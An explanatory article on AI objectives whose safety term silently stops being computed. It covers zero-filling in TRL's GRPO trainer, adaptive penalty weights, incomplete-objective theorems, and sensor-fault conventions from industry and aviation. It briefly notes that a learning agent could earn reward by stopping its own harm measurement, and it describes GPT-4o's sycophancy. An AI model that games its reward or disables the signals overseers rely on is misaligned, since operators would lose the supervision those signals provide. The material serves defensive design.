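# What an AI system should do when one term of its objective silently stops being computed

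## What does it mean for one term of an objective to stop being computed?

An AI system that learns from a score, or uses one to choose its actions, has an objective, which is a quantity its designers want it to make as large as possible. A single measure rarely covers everything they care about. For example, a robot that clears out a storeroom should work fast but also leave the shelves standing. Designers therefore often write the objective as a sum of terms, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. Each term depends on a measurement, which can fail when a sensor dies, a server stops responding or records go missing. The remaining terms then determine what the system pursues. Few experiments have removed a single term from a working objective, so much of the evidence on what should happen next comes from related problems, chiefly learning agents that can no longer observe any of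 their reward and industrial plants that lose an instrument.

### Objectives with several terms

Many of these objectives are used in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system (the agent) tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Bista (2026) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than immediate ones. An action that earns little reward now can still be the right one if it leads to larger rewards later.

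A reward can come from a formula, an instrument or another AI model. For language models, it often comes from a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's preferences between answers and then rates new answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process, in which developers train a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preference data, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. In that last stage, the reward may well come from a different program on a different machine, so it can be unreachable.

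During long training runs, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog an experiment that used several intermediate checkpoints from one training run of its o3 model to track a change in the model's behaviour. Software in use can also save checkpoints of its own state.

A side term is a part of the objective that guards something other than the main task. An early example is the penalty for changing the environment that *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) adds to the task reward. The penalty measures how far the present state has moved from a baseline state, and a scaling parameter sets its weight against the task reward. With a suitable weight, an agent walks around a vase because the gain from taking the direct route is smaller than the penalty for breaking it. It will still break eggs when the task requires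 it, because the task reward for doing so is large.

Newer objectives have the same structure. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains language models that use software tools, and its reward adds an alignment score between 0 and 3 to a format score between 0 and 2, then subtracts a length penalty. The penalty is zero up to 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and grows linearly after that, so an 800-token turn loses one point. The alignment score comes from a judge that reads the full record of the model's work, while the format score depends only on syntax and the length penalty only on a token count. If the judge failed, the other two terms could still be computed, and their sum would reward short, correctly formatted output regardless of what the model had done. This pattern is probably common, because the terms that require the most judgement also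 tend to rely most on outside systems.

A smaller example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the storeroom robot can work in three ways, and its designers have set

score = task value − 2 × damage.

| Way of working | Task value | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Quick | 8 | 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Reckless | 10 | 8 | 10 − 16 = −6 |

The figures are invented, but typically the more the robot gets done, the more it breaks. With both terms present, careful work ranks first. The task value alone would rank the three in reverse order, so only the side term keeps the robot careful.

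### How a term goes missing

A lost term is a side term that the system no longer computes, although what the term measures still matters. When the robot's damage sensor fails, the shelves are as breakable as before, the designers still want to avoid breaking them, and the formula still includes the factor of 2. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, where the environment keeps generating rewards even when the agent cannot see them.

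This sets the problem apart from that of a badly designed reward, where, as Bista warns, an agent may learn behaviour that is optimal by the numbers and wrong in practice. It also differs from a term that still works but counts for too little. OpenAI ran into that in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on reward signals from various sources, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The account doesn't suggest that any signal had stopped arriving. The equivalent for the robot would be to cut the weight on damage from 2 to 0.5, after which quick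 work scores 7 and the other two score 6 each. Losing the damage term would instead leave the weight at 2 but remove the number it multiplies.

Some losses crash the program or show an operator a warning. A silent loss raises no error, and the system goes on running as if the term were present. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides failures into signaled and unsignaled ones, and a silent loss is of the unsignaled kind. The paper also points out that the mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or by giving no signal when it should. A loss can therefore be silent even in a system whose designers provided a check. The paper uses "silent failure" in a different sense, for a failure in which a component delivers no output at all. A dead sensor that trips an alarm has failed silently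 in that sense, but it is not a silent loss as defined here, because the alarm reported it.

In the simplest case, no value arrives for the term. For example, if a damage sensor fails and sends nothing, the program that adds up the score is missing a number. What the program does then may depend on a default setting that nobody chose with this case in mind.

A term can also stop being computed while the program keeps using its last value. Suppose a reward model on a remote server rates damage from camera images, and the connection drops. A program that keeps the latest rating in memory may go on using it, so the damage figure stays the same even after the robot moves to a different shelf and starts working differently. Avižienis and colleagues list stuck output among the ways designers may deliberately let a component fail, as preferable to erratic values. That preference is less obvious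 for a term that steers behaviour, because a steady number makes the term look as if it is still working.

The hardest form to notice is a plausible but false value. Suppose the damage figure comes from a log of breakages, and six of eight records never reach the database, so the program counts only two. Reckless work then scores 10 − 4 = 6, the same as careful work. The data has no gap or frozen reading, and 2 is an ordinary figure. In the taxonomy this is a content failure, in which a component delivers wrong information. The taxonomy also includes timing failures, in which information arrives too early or too late. A damage reading that arrives after the robot has acted on the sum is effectively missing for that step.

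One form of this failure can turn into another as data moves through a system. For example, a dead sensor sends nothing, the software next to it fills the gap with the previous reading, and the program that computes the score receives a repeated old value with no sign of the fault. A validity flag, which is sent with a value to show whether the sensor computed it properly, can carry that information to the scoring program if every program in between passes it on.

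Losing a term need not lead to harm. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish an error, an incorrect part of the system's internal state, from a failure, a deviation in the service the system delivers. Whether an error leads to a failure depends on the system's redundancy and on whether the system ever uses the incorrect part of its state. If the storeroom job could only be done carefully, the robot could go all day without its damage term and behave no differently.

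### Loss in training and loss in deployment

During training, the score determines what the system learns. OpenAI says that its own models write responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. If a side term is missing for part of this process, the updates made during that time optimize a different objective. This may cause no damage at the time, particularly if the training takes place in a simulation, but the policy keeps what it has learned after the sensor is working again, at least until further training corrects it. Because the return adds up rewards over many steps, a wrong reward at one step also distorts how good the actions that led up to it appear.

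In deployment, the effect depends on whether the system consults the score when it acts. A planning system scores each option before choosing, so a lost term can change its next choice. Its choices recover once the term is back, but any damage already done to the shelves remains. A system with a fixed policy no longer needs the reward to act, so losing the damage term does not change its behaviour. However, if its operators were using the damage score to spot trouble or block bad actions, they lose that supervision. Systems that keep learning while in use are open to both effects.

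The two phases can overlap. Avižienis and colleagues also divide a system's life into development and use, but they count maintenance, including every modification made during use, as a development process. A company that retrains a model already serving customers is doing development work on a system in use. If a term stops being computed during that retraining, the public receives the resulting model with the next update.

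The length of the gap matters in both phases. The exposure window is the time from when the term is lost until the system has responded. For a training run, the number of updates made in that window is more informative than the number of seconds, and for the robot, the number of shelves it has reached is more informative.

### Terms from safety engineering

Engineers were designing for lost signals long before machine learning, and much of their vocabulary carries over.

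A fail-safe design responds to a fault in a way that causes little or no harm. The standard example is a railway signal. The relay behind the green light needs current to hold it at green, so a broken wire or a flat battery turns the signal red. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 236.786* (1968), states the general rule, called the closed circuit principle, that when a normally live circuit loses its current, whatever it controls goes to its most restrictive condition. But if a stray wire from another circuit touches the relay's wire, current flows and the signal can show green when it should show red. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure, and it is the railway equivalent of a plausible but false value.

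"Fail-safe" describes the consequences of a failure and doesn't imply that service will continue. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit normal service would have brought.

Fail-open and fail-closed describe what happens to whatever the failed part controls. An electric lock on a fire exit should fail open, so that people can leave during a power cut. A spring-loaded valve on a gas line fails closed because the spring shuts it when the power is lost. Neither is always safe, since a fire exit that failed closed would trap people inside. An AI system that checks each action against a side term before carrying it out fails open if it goes ahead when the check returns no answer, and fails closed if it holds the action back.

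A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, usually because it has spare parts or capacity. For example, an airliner that loses one engine can keep flying on the others. Designers need this property where service cannot stop, but it has limits. Some aircraft carry three of the same instrument so that the system can identify the one whose reading differs, but the system switches itself off after a second fault.

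A safe state is a condition in which the system can stay without causing unacceptable harm. For example, when a lift's cable breaks, the brakes grip the rails and hold the car in place. American rules for automatic train control are stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 236.1003 Definitions* defines a safe state as one that "cannot cause" death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment when the system fails. Few AI systems could meet that standard. Even the looser definition requires that the system be able to stay in the safe state, and a drone hovering in place is safe only until its battery runs down.

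### The possible responses

A system that has lost a side term can respond in several ways, some of which can be combined. Zero-filling replaces the missing value with zero. Masking excludes samples with a missing value from the learning update during training. Holding reuses the last valid reading. Estimation predicts the missing value from other information, such as the damage that the same way of working caused on earlier days, and uses the prediction in its place. Halting stops the system, or the part of it that depends on the term. Rollback returns the system to a checkpoint. A conservative fallback is a simpler, more restricted way of operating that stays acceptable without the lost term. For the storeroom robot, this might mean doing only careful work.

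## What happens when the missing term is counted as zero?

Zero is an easy default for a program that adds up a score, since the sum still runs without an error. For the storeroom robot, zero-filling the damage term turns "task value − 2 × damage" into plain task value. Careful work still scores 6, but quick work rises from 4 to 8 and reckless work from −6 to 10. A robot that picks the highest score therefore switches from careful work to reckless work, which its designers had ranked last. Zero-filling inflates scores most for the actions the term was meant to prevent. Zero is correct for careful work, which does no damage, but it overstates the score of reckless work by 16.

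### Why another constant does no better

An obvious repair is to fill the gap with a more pessimistic number. It makes no difference to the ranking, as long as every option gets the same one:

| Way of working | Damage read as 0 | Damage read as 4 | Damage read as 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | −2 | −10 |
| Quick | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Reckless | 10 | 2 | −6 |

Reckless work still scores higher, and by the same margin, whatever constant replaces the missing term. If two actions have task values A and B, and the program subtracts the same amount c from both, the difference between them is (A − c) − (B − c) = A − B. Holding the last valid reading has the same flaw if the program applies that reading to every option. A substitute can restore the ranking only if it differs between actions, as an estimate may. Experiments on agents with unobservable rewards have compared estimates with zero-filling.

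The argument depends on the constant applying to every option. Suppose the robot can also stand idle, and the program gives idleness a fixed score of 0 that doesn't depend on the sensor. With damage read as 8, all three ways of working score below zero, so the robot stops. With damage read as 4, reckless work still beats standing idle, by 2 to 0. A high enough damage constant therefore halts the robot indirectly, but the designers would have to know how high to set it. Similarly, when rewards add up over time and the agent can end the task early, a fixed penalty at every step favours finishing sooner but doesn't favour finishing carefully.

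Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning give some idea of what an agent does when its side term is always zero, because they usually include a baseline agent trained to ignore cost, the benchmark's measure of harm. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of simulated tasks in which agents act on what they see, this agent set the upper bound on both reward and cost in every environment. Another agent learned from reward minus cost and found a compromise between the two. If its cost were counted as zero, its objective would become the same as the baseline's. The comparison is indirect, because the baseline agent never had a cost signal to lose. An agent that had already learned careful habits would start out safer, and these results don't show how quickly it would abandon them.

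### Why losing the whole reward is different

If the robot lost both its task value and its damage reading, and the program replaced each with zero, all three ways of working would score 0. The robot would have no basis for choosing among them, and a learning system would have nothing to learn from. That is a nuisance, and it can be dangerous if the robot then acts at random, but the scores would not favour any particular behaviour.

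When only the side term is missing, the other terms still rank the options clearly, and the system keeps optimising at full strength for the options they rank highest. This limits how much designers can infer from research such as that of Parisi and colleagues, whose agents cannot observe any of their reward at certain times. Those agents mainly risk failing to learn, whereas the storeroom robot would keep learning, and might even appear to learn faster, because it no longer gives up task value to protect the shelves.

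### When only some readings are missing

Outages are often partial. A sensor may fail for some actions and work for others, and then the zeros no longer cancel. Suppose reckless work shakes the damage sensor loose, while careful and quick work leave it running. The scores become 6, 4 and 10, so reckless work scores highest because only its penalty is missing. If the sensor had failed only during careful work, the scores would have stayed at 6, 4 and −6.

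The sign of the term decides which actions gain. Damage can't go below zero, so zero is the best possible score for a penalty. For a benefit that starts at zero, it is the worst. The designers could have written the same goal as a benefit by measuring how much of the shelving stays intact, on a scale from 0 to 8:

score = task value + 2 × shelving intact.

Careful work then scores 6 + 16 = 22, quick work 8 + 12 = 20, and reckless work 10 + 0 = 10. This version adds 16 to every score, so the order and the gaps stay the same. But a failed reading now has the opposite effect. A failure during reckless work changes nothing, while a failure during careful work drops its score to 6, so quick work wins. In a complete outage, both versions give scores of 6, 8 and 10.

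Real objectives can include both rewards and penalties. In the reward from *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the judge's alignment score runs from 0 to 3, so an answer would receive the worst possible mark if the judge timed out and the program entered zero. The same reward includes a length penalty, so entering zero for a missing token count would make a long answer look short and raise its score. When the missing term is a penalty, a learning agent would also earn reward for any behaviour that happens to stop the measurement.

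### How one training library skips missing rewards

TRL, a software library from Hugging Face for training language models, has a rule for missing rewards that amounts to zero-filling by default. The rule is part of its implementation of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares a model's answers with each other. As Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation explains, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, eight by default, and one or more reward functions score them. The trainer then calculates each answer's advantage:

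advantage = (answer's reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the formula subtracts the group average, adding the same constant to every answer's score doesn't change the advantages here either.

A reward function may return None instead of a number. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* converts None into NaN ("not a number", a marker for an undefined value), multiplies each reward by its weight, and adds up the results with a function that skips NaN entries. Skipping an entry has the same effect as adding zero. The answer stays in the learning update with the total from its other rewards, rather than being masked out.

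Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt. A task reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a safety penalty subtracts 2 for an unsafe answer.

| Answer | Task reward | Safety penalty | Total with all readings | Total with no safety readings | Total with only the first missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct, unsafe | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Correct, safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
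| 3. Wrong, safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Wrong, unsafe | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Group average | | | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With all readings present, the two safe answers score above the average and the two unsafe ones score below it, so training favours safety. With no safety readings, training encourages both correct answers equally and discourages both wrong answers equally, regardless of safety. When only the first reading is missing, the unsafe correct answer ties with the safe correct one for the top score. The third answer, which is safe but wrong, drops from half a point above the average to exactly average, so training no longer encourages it, even though its own reading was present.

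The average total rises from −0.5 to 0.5 when the safety readings disappear. Someone watching a graph of total reward could mistake the outage for progress.

TRL can also combine rewards with a setting called "normalize_then_sum", which puts each reward on a common scale before adding them up. Within the group, it subtracts each reward's average and divides by that reward's standard deviation. A missing value again adds nothing to the sum, but zero on this scale is the group average, so the trainer in effect treats the missing reading as average. In the example, the three remaining safety readings are 0, 0 and −2, so the first answer is treated as if it had scored their average, about −0.67, when its true penalty was −2. Using the sample standard deviation, the combined scores are about 0.87, 1.44, −0.29 and −2.02. The unsafe correct answer now scores below the safe correct one, but it still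 scores well above the safe wrong answer, with which it would have tied had all the readings arrived. A safe answer with a missing reading would instead lose some of the credit it deserved. If the whole group loses its safety readings, only the task reward counts.

Hugging Face designed the skipping for rewards that don't apply to a sample. Its documentation gives the example of training on a mix of mathematics and programming, where the mathematics reward returns None for a programming prompt. Skipping is correct there because all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so the mathematics reward is missing for all of them and its absence can't favour one over another. The code can't distinguish this case from an outage, because the reward is None in both.

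Some reward functions also return None when a reward applies but can't be computed. A copy of the library's documentation on Mintlify describes a built-in accuracy reward that does this if the program can't parse the reference solution. The harm is again limited, because every answer in the group has the same reference solution. It would not be limited in this way if a remote safety judge timed out on one answer in eight.

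The reward function's code determines whether an outage reaches the trainer as None. An error that the function doesn't handle would normally stop the run. But a programmer who wants a long run to survive brief server failures might catch the error and return None, and the reward then disappears silently. The trainer logs a warning only if every reward function returns None for the same answer, so a working task reward suppresses it. The trainer also records each reward's average separately, where a complete outage would appear as an undefined value. In a partial outage, the average covers only the answers with a reading and may look normal.

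A labeling mistake in the documentation's mixed-task example shows how losing every reward term differs from losing only one. The programming prompts are labeled "code", but the function that should score them checks for "coding", so it always returns None. The mathematics function also returns None for these prompts, so every answer to them gets a total of zero, the advantages are zero, and the trainer issues its warning. If the example had also included a reward for short answers, the trainer would have issued no warning, and the model would have learned to write short programs whether or not they worked.

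### Adaptive penalty weights

So far the weight on the side term has stayed fixed. In constrained reinforcement learning, designers instead set a budget for the cost, and training adjusts the weight to keep the cost within it. As Bista explains, the weight grows while the policy exceeds the budget, which strengthens the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the usual rule, which adds a multiple of the excess cost to the weight after each update and never lets the weight go negative. With a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 25, both of which appear in their experiments, the rule is

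w = max(0, w + 0.01 × (cost − 25)).

These settings are still ordinary. *RECREG* (2026) uses the same step size, and in the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) a policy counts as safe if its cost per episode (one complete attempt at the task) stays below 25.

Zero-filling harms this rule even after the outage ends. A cost of zero registers as well within budget, so each update lowers the weight by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, and a weight of 5 reaches zero after 20 updates. This decline makes little difference during the outage, because any weight multiplied by a cost of zero is zero. But if the true cost has risen to 75 by the time the sensor comes back, the program measures it correctly and gives it no weight. Each update then adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the weight needs 10 updates to return to 5, or more if the cost falls along the way. With a fixed weight, the full penalty would have returned with the first valid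 reading.

The recorded violations would also be too low. Stooke and colleagues judge training runs by summing the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit at each update. The 10 updates of recovery add 500 to that sum if the cost stays at 75, but the 20 updates of the outage add nothing because the recorded cost was zero throughout.

Newer versions of the rule depend on the cost reading in the same way:

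- *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) trains agents to defend computer networks and keeps separate weights for downtime, firewall disruption and unnecessary restores. If one of the three costs read zero, its weight would drift towards zero, while the security reward continued to push and the other two weights adjusted as usual.
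- *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a second source of information to the update, a danger score from a model that interprets images. The two signals enter as a sum, each measured against a reference level, so a false zero in either one pushes the weight down. The other signal would have to be high enough to compensate.
- *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the weight during deployment, starting from zero and updating it after every episode. If the cost reads zero from the beginning, the weight never rises and the agent never becomes more cautious.

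Mathematical guarantees don't remove the problem. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average cost can exceed the budget only by an amount that shrinks as updates accumulate, provided the weight doesn't hit its upper limit. But the proof concerns the cost figures supplied to the update rule, so the bound still holds when those figures are false zeros.

A more responsive rule would lose the weight much faster when readings go missing, and restore it much faster when they return. Stooke and colleagues found that the usual rule makes costs overshoot and oscillate because it reacts only to the accumulated excess. They added a term proportional to the current excess, with a strength of 0.25 in some experiments. At that strength, a false zero would subtract 0.25 × 25 = 6.25, wiping out a weight of 5 at the first missing reading. When a true cost of 75 came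 back, the same term would immediately add 12.5. Their smoothing of the signal would soften both jumps.

The remedy is to skip the update to w whenever the cost reading is invalid, so that the weight is still 5 when the sensor returns. The constant used to fill the gap matters in this rule, unlike in a comparison between actions. Filling the gap with exactly 25 would have the same effect as skipping the update.

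Freezing the weight has a useful side effect in the version that Stooke and colleagues use, which divides each policy update by 1 + w. At a weight of 5, the task reward changes the policy only a sixth as much as it would at a weight of zero, although some optimisers rescale their steps and would undo part of this. But the policy still learns from the task reward alone, because freezing preserves the penalty for later without replacing it in the meantime. Freezing also requires the program to detect that the reading is invalid.

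### What theory predicts for a long outage

Counting a missing term as zero gives the same objective as leaving the term out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse such objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

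Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute it counts, and score higher, so the state wouldn't have been final.

The second theorem gives a condition under which this is disastrous. For any level of wellbeing (or "utility") the person might name, the set of achievable states at or above that level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Then, from any starting point, pushing any incomplete objective to its limit eventually brings utility down to the named level or below, however low that level is, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, the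 robot can push some incomplete objective to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the assumption if each attribute contributes separately to both utility and resource use, and if raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the system counts only revenue and engagement, it drives those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls to about 14.1. Counting any other pair also leaves utility lower than at the start,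 when diversity and wellbeing were high.

For a lost side term, the theorem means that good behaviour before the outage gives no lasting protection if optimisation continues without limit. Several of its assumptions may fail in practice, though:

- **The optimisation may stop.** The theorem describes the long run and doesn't say how soon the harm begins. A short outage could end while utility is still rising. A robot whose task value has a ceiling, such as a fully cleared storeroom, may also reach it and have nothing more to gain.
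- **The attributes may not compete.** If careful work were also the fastest, the robot would gain nothing by breaking shelves.
- **The harm may have a floor.** A robot working among empty cardboard boxes can do only so much damage, however long the sensor is out.
- **The omitted attributes may stay constant.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can't change them, and its objective matches the person's in every other respect, any gain in its score is a real gain.
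- **Someone may revise the objective regularly.** They prove that this can guarantee steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too far between revisions. The objective must also cover the attributes that currently matter most.

The last case resembles an outage that lasts a limited time, since the harm depends on how much the system changes before someone steps in. The guarantee doesn't apply to outages, because it relies on a person choosing which attributes to leave out, and a fault can remove the one that matters most. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from wrong objectives. For an outage, that would mean slower or fewer updates until the term is being computed again.

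### Facebook's ranking failure

A safeguard in Facebook's ranking system failed for six months in 2021–22 before employees fixed it. The system was supposed to demote posts containing misinformation, violence and other objectionable material, but a bug caused it to promote them instead. This increased views by as much as 30 percent globally, according to *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022), which draws on reporting by The Verge, a technology news site, about an internal company report.

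Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Facebook's parent company Meta, replied that the bug had made no significant lasting difference to how much objectionable material reached users. He said that only a very small number of posts are eligible for promotion or demotion. Carpenter notes that Osborne gave no data to support this. Osborne's claim and the reported 30 percent increase in views can both be true, because an increase of that size for a small group of posts may be a tiny share of everything people see.

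The published account doesn't give the number of posts involved, the extra views they received, the kinds that benefited most, or the technical cause, so it is unclear whether a term was lost at all. A demotion counted as zero would have left the posts at their ordinary rank. Promotion suggests a different fault, perhaps a reversed sign, unless The Verge's source used the word loosely for posts that merely escaped demotion. The case is therefore weak evidence about zero-filling, but better evidence about how long a fault can go uncorrected, because the rest of the ranking system evidently kept working for six months with this part wrong.

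### When zero-filling is harmless

Counting the missing term as zero is correct when its actual value is zero. If the robot spends the afternoon charging, it breaks nothing, so a damage figure of zero is accurate even though no reading arrived. Zero is also harmless when the term doesn't apply to any of the options being compared, as with TRL's mathematics reward on a programming prompt.

Counting the missing term as zero can be harmless even when its true value isn't zero, if the remaining terms lead to the same choice. Designers can sometimes check this in advance by comparing the best option's lead on the remaining terms with the most that the lost term could take away from that lead. In the storeroom, reckless work leads by 2 on task value, but the damage term, with a weight of 2, can shift the comparison by up to 2 × 8 = 16, so zero-filling isn't safe. With a weight of 0.2, the largest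 possible shift would be 1.6, so reckless work would win whatever the sensor read, and the damage term would be too weak to protect the shelves even when it was computed.

An adaptive weight needs separate treatment even when the cost really is zero. If the robot spends 20 updates charging its battery and the program enters a cost of zero each time, the weight falls from 5 to 0, although those updates give no evidence of how carefully the robot works. The robot then returns to the shelves with no penalty for breaking them. The program should leave the weight unchanged when the robot did no work, as it should when a sensor fails.

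## How can a system tell a missing value from a true zero?

A program can skip an update or raise an alarm over a missing reading only if it can tell that the reading is missing. It can't tell from a zero alone, because a robot that breaks nothing and a robot with a dead damage sensor both report zero. The usual remedy is to reserve a signal that a valid measurement can never produce.

### Live zero in industrial sensors

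Many industrial sensors report a measurement as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). The lowest measurement corresponds to 4 mA, which engineers call a live zero. Shepard (2025), in *What's the difference between live zero and dead zero?*, contrasts this with a dead zero, where the lowest measurement corresponds to 0 mA or 0 volts, a signal that could equally well come from a failed system. With a live zero, a broken wire drops the current to 0 mA, which can't be mistaken for a low reading.

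The program that receives the current still has to check it. Suppose the storeroom robot's damage sensor spreads its scale of 0 to 8 over this range, so that

damage = (current − 4) / 2.

If the wire breaks and the program still applies the formula, it calculates damage as −2, and the robot's score rises by 4 as if it had repaired some shelves. If a programmer had added a line that turns negative damage into zero, to tidy up small errors, the program would instead record zero damage, just as it would if the robot had worked without damaging anything.

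NAMUR's recommendation NE 43, *Standardization of the Signal Level for the Failure Information of Digital Transmitters*, sets common fault levels for these signals. NAMUR is an international association of companies that use automation in the process industries. According to Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, a current between 3.8 and 20.5 mA is a measurement, and a current of 3.6 mA or less, or of 21 mA or more, means a fault. The measurement range extends slightly past 4 and 20 mA, so a sensor can go a little off its scale without appearing broken. Besides broken wires, the fault levels cover problems such as a faulty converter or a lost power supply.

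A live zero can't reveal a fault that leaves the current within the valid range. If the damage sensor sticks at 12 mA, the program will read a damage of 4 for as long as the fault lasts.

Reward models could use the same idea. If a judge scores answers from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, a zero means that no score arrived.

### Status bits and "not a number"

Digital systems can send a validity flag alongside the value. ARINC 429, a standard for passing data between instruments on commercial aircraft, does this in messages of 32 bits. AIM's *ARINC 429 Specification Tutorial* (2019) explains that bits 30 and 31 can carry the status of the source, with codes that depend on the type of data:

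| Bits 31 and 30 | Meaning for a binary number | Meaning for discrete data (such as on/off states) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Failure warning | Verified data, normal operation |
| 01 | No computed data | No computed data |
| 10 | Functional test | Functional test |
| 11 | Normal operation | Failure warning |

For a binary number, "failure warning" means that a fault in the source could make the value unreliable, while "no computed data" means that the value is unreliable for some other reason. For example, an instrument might be working properly but have nothing it can measure. TRL's None doesn't distinguish between these two cases. The "functional test" code marks test results so that they aren't mistaken for measurements.

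The codes 00 and 11 swap meanings between the two columns, so a receiver that used the wrong column would read a failure as normal operation. A third format, binary-coded decimal, uses 00 and 11 for plus and minus, which leaves no code for a failure warning. In ordinary transmission, the receiver doesn't acknowledge messages, so the sender can't detect whether anything acted on its flag.

A program can mark a missing value with NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so a missing term is hard to overlook unless the program skips NaN values, as TRL does. But NaN can also affect results when its weight is zero. In *NaN metrics affect reward (even with weight=0.0)* (2026), mbronzi-saifh reported this problem in verifiers, a library for training language models. A measure with a weight of zero should only appear in the logs, but zero times NaN is NaN, so one undefined measure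 made the whole reward undefined.

The contributor proposed leaving zero-weight terms out of the sum. A maintainer preferred to raise an error, arguing that rewards have to be numbers. The maintainer added that the library had once accepted None but stopped after repeated problems. An error interrupts the run, but it makes the missing value visible immediately.

A safety limit can fail when the value it checks is NaN, because every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with NaN is false. If damage is NaN, the rule "stop if damage is above 4" never stops the robot, while the rule "continue only if damage is 4 or less" does. The two rules are equivalent for every ordinary number.

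### Flight 1951 and the false "normal" label

A flag helps only if the source detects its own fault. In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine people. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter suddenly gave a height of −8 feet during the approach.

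Each altimeter labels its heights "normal", "fail warn" or "non computed data", and other systems should use only those labeled "normal". The left altimeter gave that label to the false height of −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had registered a fault. Because the false height was below the 27-foot threshold and the other conditions were met, the autothrottle entered its mode for the last moments of a landing and cut the engines to idle.

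Meanwhile the autopilot, using the correct height from the right-hand altimeter, kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on its descent path, and the speed fell. A stall warning came at 460 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) pointed out that the fault was hard to spot because the aircraft was joining the descent path from above, when reduced thrust is normal. The Board attributed the crash partly to the crew's failure to monitor the speed and to carry out the recovery procedure correctly.

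This case is an analogy, because the height was an input to a controller rather than a term in an objective. But it shows how one false value can redirect part of a system while the rest works well enough to hide the problem.

The fault was also common. The Dutch Safety Board found false heights 148 times in ten months of data from this aircraft, covering 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a few of them. Boeing estimated that in 2008 its 737s of this generation had 456 incidents in which an altimeter gave a false height without a warning, and 2,075 in which a warning appeared or the altimeter didn't work. By that estimate, nearly one in five altimeter failures was silent.

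A tighter range check might have helped. The altimeter accepted −8 feet because the value was within its design range, but valid heights for an aircraft standing on the ground run only from −2 to −6 feet. A check using those limits would have rejected this reading, though not a false height of 500 feet.

Some newer 737s compared the two altimeters and allowed the landing mode only if they agreed to within 20 feet. The older autothrottle on the accident aircraft couldn't run that software, and tests after the crash showed that the comparison didn't always prevent the problem. The tests also showed that the newer autothrottle acted on heights labeled "non computed data", contrary to its design. Designers therefore need to test both whether the source sets a flag correctly and what the receiver does with it.

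### The 2003 blackout and the silent alarms

Some signals appear only when something is wrong, so their absence can mean either that the system is healthy or that the signal has failed. Similarly, if a side-effect penalty is zero for every acceptable action, a zero may come from an acceptable action or from a penalty that is no longer being computed.

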